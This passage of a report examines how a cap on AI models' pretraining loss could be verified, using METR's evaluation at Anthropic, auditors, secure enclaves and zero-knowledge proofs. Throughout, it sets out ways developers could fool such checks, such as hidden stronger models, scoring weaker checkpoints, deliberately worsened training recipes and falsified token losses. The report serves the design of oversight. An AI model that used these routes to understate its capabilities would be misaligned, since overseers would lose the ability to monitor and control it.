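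The company could discover this in time by copying the model halfway through the run, lowering the copy's learning rate and scoring it. The copy would score about 0.713, 0.03 better than the original. Subtracting 0.03 from the expected 0.72 gives 0.69, so the company would know it had to stop early or change its plans. If it waited until three quarters of the way through, the copy would score 0.699 and would itself break the limit.

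The first check could come before the run begins, because developers forecast the results of large runs from small ones. A company could file its forecast in the register, and the checker could then watch any run forecast to finish near the limit.

Forecasts would become more important the longer a limit stayed in place. Larsen and colleagues warn that companies under a limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them in full. Those methods would allow very fast progress if a company later broke the limit. A single run might then take the loss far below it, and a checker expecting a gradual approach would have no warning.

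The last essential score comes at the end of pretraining, before reinforcement learning starts and before staff use the model in their research. A model can speed up the company's work from its first day of internal use, whether or not the company releases it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside evaluator, has examined some of the records that such a check would need. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time staff and fifteen interviews. METR was not paid, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

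METR, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says it had access to metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. The dates when each model became available to most employees were among the most useful records, because they let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

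METR worked from records and interviews. According to Brinsa, it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. It could examine how Anthropic had analysed its data and learn about models the public had not seen, but it relied on Anthropic's records to know which model had produced which score. Relying on those records is good enough for estimating a trend, but a company facing a cap would have more reason to substitute one model for another, so the checker would have to run the test itself.

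That kind of access also has a precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought. An evaluator checking a loss would need to combine the two exercises, with access to both the training records and the models, including the base models.

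METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

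When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR suggested Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

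Readers cannot fully assess the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

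The redactions did more damage here than they would to a loss score, because METR had to combine many kinds of evidence into a judgement. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different answer. Two competent testers who run the same model on the same files in the same way will get almost exactly the same loss, so readers need to trust that the tester followed the procedure but don't need to trust the tester's judgement. But the claim that a company has no stronger model depends on compute records, interviews and a decision about how hard to look, and redactions would hide most of the reasons for believing it.

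### Publishing a score that rivals could exploit

Anthropic said its redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in November. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

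White's letter is dated 4 December, the day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. A few days earlier, Don't Worry About the Vase had quoted Nathan Calvin's guess that the unredacted METR report contained Anthropic's perplexity scores, though Calvin stressed that he had no private information. If he was right, Anthropic withheld information in early November that it was willing to publish a month later. OpenAI had published first in the meantime, and Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind". Companies may be more willing to release their scores when their rivals do too, so having everyone publish on the same day would probably meet less resistance.

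A rival can learn from a published loss that the score is achievable and roughly how far behind it is, but not much about how to match it. If it also knew how much compute the run took, it could work out how efficient the other company's methods were. With the training code and data, it could copy them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. An auditor could therefore publish the loss and a finding on each of the four claims, while keeping the register of runs private.

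Publishing only whether each company was above the limit would reveal even less, but a pass without the score can mislead. Brinsa recounts that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In the same way, losses of 0.701 and 0.780 would both count as "above 0.70", although the first company would be about to cross the limit and the second would be six months away at OpenAI's 2026 pace. An auditor could announce the pass immediately and publish the exact score three months later, when it would be about 0.04 nats out of date.

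The agreement with the auditor would have to specify what a company could redact. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, which would include an unpublished loss. Under the same terms, a company that had crossed a limit could remove the number that showed it. METR could have disclosed that a redaction had affected its findings, which would at least warn other companies, but a cap needs a stronger rule, under which the company could redact its methods but the auditor could always publish whether the model had crossed the limit.

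Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis of OpenAI's curve, thinks that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were more advanced than it is. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, which would also let other scientists judge whether the investigators were competent or too friendly to the company. A loss cap partly avoids this vagueness, because "this model scores 0.71 on this text" is a precise statement, and Cotra has called perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible schemes. But the safety milestone that would let developers exceed the cap is as vague as the statements Cotra criticizes, and an auditor could not check it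 until someone made it more specific.

Companies could share detailed information privately with competitors instead of publishing it. Cotra describes this as very tough, both socially and legally, and reports that people have tried to set up such a programme and found it very difficult in practice. Researchers at AI companies therefore learn about one another's work mainly from public documents. If an auditor received every company's records and published only the scores, rivals would not need to exchange anything sensitive. The companies would still want legal advice on the agreement itself, because it would commit competitors to a common limit on their products.

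### Evaluators, auditors and governments

Embedded evaluators work inside a company with access close to that of its staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to them in September 2026 and called on other developers to do the same. He called them the key step in making any slowdown commitment verifiable and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI has reportedly made a similar commitment.

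Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and has held early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face. It plans to give evaluators access to processes, systems and data comparable to its own risk assessment teams' access. If that includes the training logs and the base models, an embedded evaluator could check all four claims and score a model during a training run instead of months afterwards.

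Anthropic's criteria for an independent evaluator include that it hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on that company financially. METR's unpaid work in the autumn met the financial criterion, but permanent teams at several companies would cost far more. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on one study of one company. If developers paid into a common fund in proportion to their computing power, an evaluator's income would not depend on pleasing the company it was checking.

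Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

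An evaluator with social ties to the developer might accept an explanation that a stranger would question when searching for undisclosed models. Using evaluators from several organizations would reduce this risk, and Anthropic plans to do so. Social ties matter little when calculating a loss, since a second tester could repeat the calculation.

Revocable access is a more serious problem for a cap, because a company could remove its evaluators just as a training run approached the limit. The evaluators' contracts could allow them to announce that their access had ended, and the developers could agree to treat withdrawing access as a breach. Other companies would then know that something was wrong, though not what. Bank supervisors are in a stronger position because a bank has no legal right to send them away.

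More AI companies will soon have outside auditors. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so they will choose their auditors before those standards exist.

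The words "auditors or evaluators" could cover very different work. An accounting firm might check that a company followed its own written procedures, such as keeping a register of training runs, without ever running a model. Accountants are used to reconciling records, so this would help find undisclosed models, but it would not show that the base model's score was right. The companies are hiring the auditors, so they will presumably also pay them and negotiate what they may inspect and publish. Sam Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could further the Accord's aim of shared safety standards. If the companies agreed, they could write access to base models and training logs into the auditors' contracts from the start.

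Governments could fund checks and, with the right laws, demand access that a company could not withdraw. Without that power, a request achieves little, as the parliamentary committee found. Mowshowitz supports Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and related information. A subpoena could produce training records after the fact, but it is poorly suited to scoring a model halfway through a training run.

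A government institute with technical staff would be better suited to that work. The UK's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models, which White's letter describes as a partnership. Such an institute could hold the secret test text and run it on base models from several companies. It would also need the right to inspect compute records to look for undisclosed models, but developers might refuse to give those records to a foreign government.

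Larsen and colleagues support the loss cap if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and they note that Pachocki does not specify one. An evaluator could report that a company's model scored 0.72, and 0.69 after a short extra training pass, but the adjudicator would have to decide which score counted, whether a claim of contamination was justified, and what should happen when a company refused to show a record.

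If each company's evaluator made those rulings separately, the same training recipe might pass at one company and fail at another. A single adjudicator could apply the same rules to every evaluator's findings. But it would need to see every company's results, so the developers would have to trust it with more of their secrets than any one evaluator holds.

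## Can a score be proved without revealing the model or the test data?

Suppose a developer reports a loss of 0.71 on a secret test. It won't release its weights, the test's owner won't release the text, and rivals want better evidence than the developer's word. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in safety testing in *Double Blind Evals*. They know of no developer that has given an outside evaluator unencrypted copies of a leading model's weights to let the evaluator keep its benchmark secret.

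Two technologies could prove a score without revealing the model or the test data. Secure hardware can run the test without letting either side see the other's files, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that the developer calculated the score correctly. Both depend on cryptographic commitments.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment is a published fingerprint that fixes a file without showing it:

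c = H(r, W)

Here W is the file, such as a model's weights, and r is a long random number. H is a hash function, which turns an input of any size into a short code. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same code, so the developer cannot swap in other weights after publishing c. The random number stops outsiders from checking guesses. Without it, someone who suspected the test came from a certain archive could hash the archive's files and look for a match.

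The developer should commit to its base model because, as Kaplan notes, loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. The test's owner commits to the text. Each side commits by sharing a cryptographic fingerprint, and both agree on a scoring program. The developer then proves that the model matching the first fingerprint has a loss of 0.71 on the text matching the second. If the developer ran the test on a weaker checkpoint, the model's fingerprint would not match.

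For a large collection of documents, the owner can use a Merkle tree. The owner hashes each document into a short code, hashes the codes together in pairs until only one is left, and publishes that one. To show later that a document was in the collection, the owner reveals the document and the other codes needed to recompute the published one. For 10 billion documents, that takes about 34 codes.

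### Running the test on secure hardware

A secure enclave is a part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so that even the machine's operator cannot read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use one to test a private model on private data:

1. The enclave starts up and creates a pair of encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement, called an attestation, that contains the public key and a fingerprint of the running software.
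2. The developer and the test's owner check the signature and confirm that the software is the program they agreed on.
3. Each encrypts its files so that only the enclave can open them, then uploads them.
4. The enclave decrypts the files, computes their fingerprints and runs the test.
5. It releases one overall result, with a signed statement linking that result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the data.

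The team tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on an Amazon enclave without a graphics processor (GPU). The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. The team also rounded the weights to four bits to save memory, which would raise a loss score.

Newer hardware removes most of these limits. Trask and colleagues, most of them at Google or the privacy group OpenMined, ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU. They tested it on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and reported an overhead of less than 5%. A 2024 pilot had used only GPT-2 and a five-row sample of questions.

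*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested models with up to 397 billion parameters on a machine with eight newer GPUs. Encryption slowed well-configured systems by 1% to 3%. The slowdown reached 30% to 40% with poor software settings, or when the model read a lot of text and wrote little. A loss test involves only reading, so it could be slowed by that much. But scoring 25 million tokens with a trillion active parameters takes only about 35 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier for a company's chips, and a 40% slowdown would add 14.

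Memory is a tighter constraint. A trillion-parameter model with 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, while the eight GPUs hold about 1,460. The tester could split the model across two machines, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure encrypted traffic between machines. The tester could also keep the weights in the computer's encrypted main memory and load a few layers at a time. At the 10 gigabytes a second they measured for each GPU, eight GPUs could load the whole model in about 25 seconds. They could process a large batch of text on each pass.

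### What secure hardware asks people to trust

Trusting the signature requires trusting the hardware's maker, which installs and certifies the secret key. Anyone who extracted that key could sign any score. Trask and colleagues argue that the maker and the cloud provider would have to collude to defeat the system. In their pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the test's owners relied on the chip makers being independent of Google. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, Amazon was both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider. A cap should therefore not rely on hardware designed by the developer under test or by one of its major investors.

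Researchers have also broken into enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that infer secrets from a chip's behaviour and others that give it false information about where data sits in memory. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that the H100's attestation does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. That matters if the machine is in the developer's own building, where the developer's staff could work on it undisturbed. Running the test on several makers' hardware would make a false score harder to produce but a leak more likely, since one broken enclave is enough to expose the weights and the text.

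The program inside the enclave must also be checked. Trask and colleagues let a developer hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved operations that cannot send data out. This protects the test text, but the developer could still distort the score. For example, dividing a model's raw outputs by 1.3 is ordinary arithmetic, but it usually raises the loss. The visible part of the program should therefore calculate the loss from the raw outputs, and could also search for the rescaling that gives the lowest loss.

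The enclave should release only the average loss and a few agreed breakdowns. Token-by-token losses help an auditor find distortions, but releasing them would reveal a lot about the model, so the agreed program can analyze them inside the enclave instead.

### How a zero-knowledge proof works

The developer can run the test itself and publish a zero-knowledge proof that weights matching its commitment give the stated loss. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip maker, and the proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

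Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. To check a claim that A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and test whether

A(Br) = Cr

For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, computing the full product takes about 550 billion multiplications, while this check takes about 200 million. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and any entry of C is wrong, the check passes with probability at most 1/p.

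A real proof applies related checks to commitments, so the verifier never sees the matrices. It uses lookup tables for other steps, such as turning raw outputs into probabilities. The developer must derive the random numbers by hashing its commitments, which prevents it from choosing convenient ones. Solberg (2026) calculates in *Sable* that a false proof would pass with a probability of about 1 in 10³¹.

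In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to show that a model with private weights reached a stated accuracy or fairness score on public data. Proofs for large language models were still very slow. The table uses Solberg's figures to compare zkLLM, a 2024 system, with two systems from November 2026. The last column is an estimate that assumes constant speed.

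| System | Model | Tokens in the measured run | Proving time on one GPU | Estimate for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | 803 s | 4.5 days |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (16 billion active) | 24,576 | 223 s | 2.5 hours |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 16,384 | 253 s | 4.3 hours |

Anthropic and academic collaborators developed FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify compliance with "AI pacing requirements". Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it works in batches. It still uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running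 the model normally.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to Maverick's weights takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof covers up to 1,024 tokens and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Checking a million tokens would therefore take about 4.6 hours, which is longer than proving them takes. The team proved the protocol's security in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

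### What proving a loss would cost

Solberg prices the GPU used for Sable at $2.50 an hour, so proving a million tokens for the 32.5-billion-parameter model would cost about $11. FlashProve and Sable's fastest run each take about half a trillionth of a second of GPU time per active parameter per token. At that rate, proving a million tokens for a model with a trillion active parameters would take 130 to 160 GPU-hours and cost $330 to $390 at the same hourly price. A 25-million-token test would cost just under $10,000. The estimates for the larger model are rough because they extrapolate from a model about 30 times smaller.

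They also assume that someone adapts the systems to prove a loss. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the single most likely token after a passage, but a loss requires the probability of each actual next token. The extra work looks modest. The Qwen model has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so 4,096 positions involve 0.62 billion probabilities, and Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens already makes 108 billion table lookups. Ten more lookups for each probability would add only about 6%. Long contexts are a bigger obstacle, because Sable ran out of GPU memory on a sequence of 32,000 tokens.

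A cheaper approach is to prove only a random sample. The developer first commits to its loss on every token. The verifier then picks some tokens and asks for full proofs of those. If the developer has falsified a fraction f of the losses, the chance that k random checks all miss them is

(1 − f)^k

Adding 10 nats to 0.3% of the tokens raises the average by 0.03 nats. To catch this change with 99% probability, the verifier has to check 1,533 tokens. If each check needs its own 1,024-token proof, the developer has to prove about 1.6 million tokens instead of 25 million.

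Sampling systems designed for other purposes may tolerate too much incorrect computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system for catching providers who save money by substituting a cheaper model. Its default settings allow almost half of the computation to be wrong. Those settings may be strict enough to expose a substituted model, but a developer could hide a breach of a loss limit by falsifying far less of the computation.

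### The proof may describe a slightly different model

Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, whose rounding can change with the hardware and the order of operations. Proof systems need exact arithmetic, so FlashProve and Sable first convert the model into a version that uses only whole numbers. Song objects that the proof then applies to the converted version rather than the model the company runs.

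Solberg measured the difference on WikiText-2. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had a perplexity of 5.580, compared with 5.151 for the original. The table converts the increases for all three models into loss, and then into equivalent progress at the 2026 pace of OpenAI's released models.

| Model | Increase in perplexity | Increase in loss (nats) | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 8.3% | 0.080 | 6 months |
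| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 0.064 | 5 months |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.9% | 0.019 | 6 weeks |

A valid proof could therefore put a model above a limit of 0.70 when its true loss was 0.64. The gap on code may be different, and better conversions can shrink it. One change in how Sable scales its numbers removed 53% of the gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B without slowing the proof. Keeping more precision in part of the calculation would remove 37% of the gap for Qwen2.5-32B, but Solberg estimates that proofs of 4,096 tokens would take 1.3 times as long.

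The developer could also choose a conversion that makes the score worse than necessary. Fixing the conversion program in advance would prevent this, but someone must still confirm that the whole-number weights came from the real model. In Schnabl and colleagues' method, the enclave loads the original model, makes the rounded version itself and signs a statement linking the two fingerprints. The enclave could also score both versions on the same text to measure how much the scores differ.

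### Who gets to see the test text?

A zero-knowledge proof hides the developer's secrets from the verifier, but the developer still sees the test text because it needs the text to run the model. Other cryptographic methods can compute on data that stays encrypted throughout, but *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that these add significant overhead of their own.

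The test's owner can instead withhold the text until every developer has committed to its weights, then publish the text so that anyone can check the proofs. Each round therefore needs new text, whereas text kept in an enclave can be reused.

### Proofs about training data

If the test text was available before the developer committed to the model's weights, showing that the model did not train on it requires evidence about the training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls a method for providing such evidence a proof of training data.

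"Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data" proposes that a developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number that determines a training run's random choices. Otherwise, the developer could search for a seed that made a false account of the run look right. The paper also uses the fact that a model briefly predicts text better just after training on it. If a developer says that a document was in a certain batch, checkpoints from around that point should show this improvement on the document. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attempts to fake a training record.

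Showing that the test text was absent from the training data is much harder. A 25-million-token test would be one part in 800,000 of a 20-trillion-token training run. A verifier that repeated a random 1% of the run would have only about a 1% chance of finding a test that the developer had inserted at one point. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that checking every step amounts to repeating the training, and developers may be reluctant to hand over checkpoints.

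A zero-knowledge proof of the entire training run would avoid both problems, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a method of this kind for large language models. It looks impractical for a leading model, though. If proving training had the same overhead as FlashProve's proofs, the proof would use at least 70 times as much computing power as the run itself. Training inside enclaves would add far less overhead. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10% to 13% on eight GPUs, but they did not test the thousands of machines that a large run needs. The enclaves could compare all incoming data with the test text and sign a statement that they found no match.

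Under a cap, a developer would more often want to prove the opposite, that its low score came from text the model had memorized, which is easier. If the developer had published the root of a Merkle tree of its training data before seeing the test, it could reveal the path to each document that matches the test. The verifier could then use the method from Choi and colleagues to check that the model had trained on those documents.

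### What the proofs cannot settle

All of these methods start with weights the developer chooses to commit to. If it commits to a weak model and keeps a stronger one secret, the proof for the weak model is still valid. Provable inference could make hidden models somewhat harder to run. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, lists two such uses: a regulator could confirm that hardware is serving customers, or that a company serves only approved models. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one reply in a thousand would add 7% to 9.5% to the computing power a company uses for replies. But a regulator could not ask for proofs from a data centre it did not know about.

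A proof of the score also cannot show whether the developer made the score worse during training. If skipping the learning rate decay left the base model with a loss of 0.72 instead of 0.69, an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof will correctly confirm 0.72. A proof of training could show that the developer had followed its declared recipe, including any decay, but somebody would still have to decide whether that recipe was acceptable.
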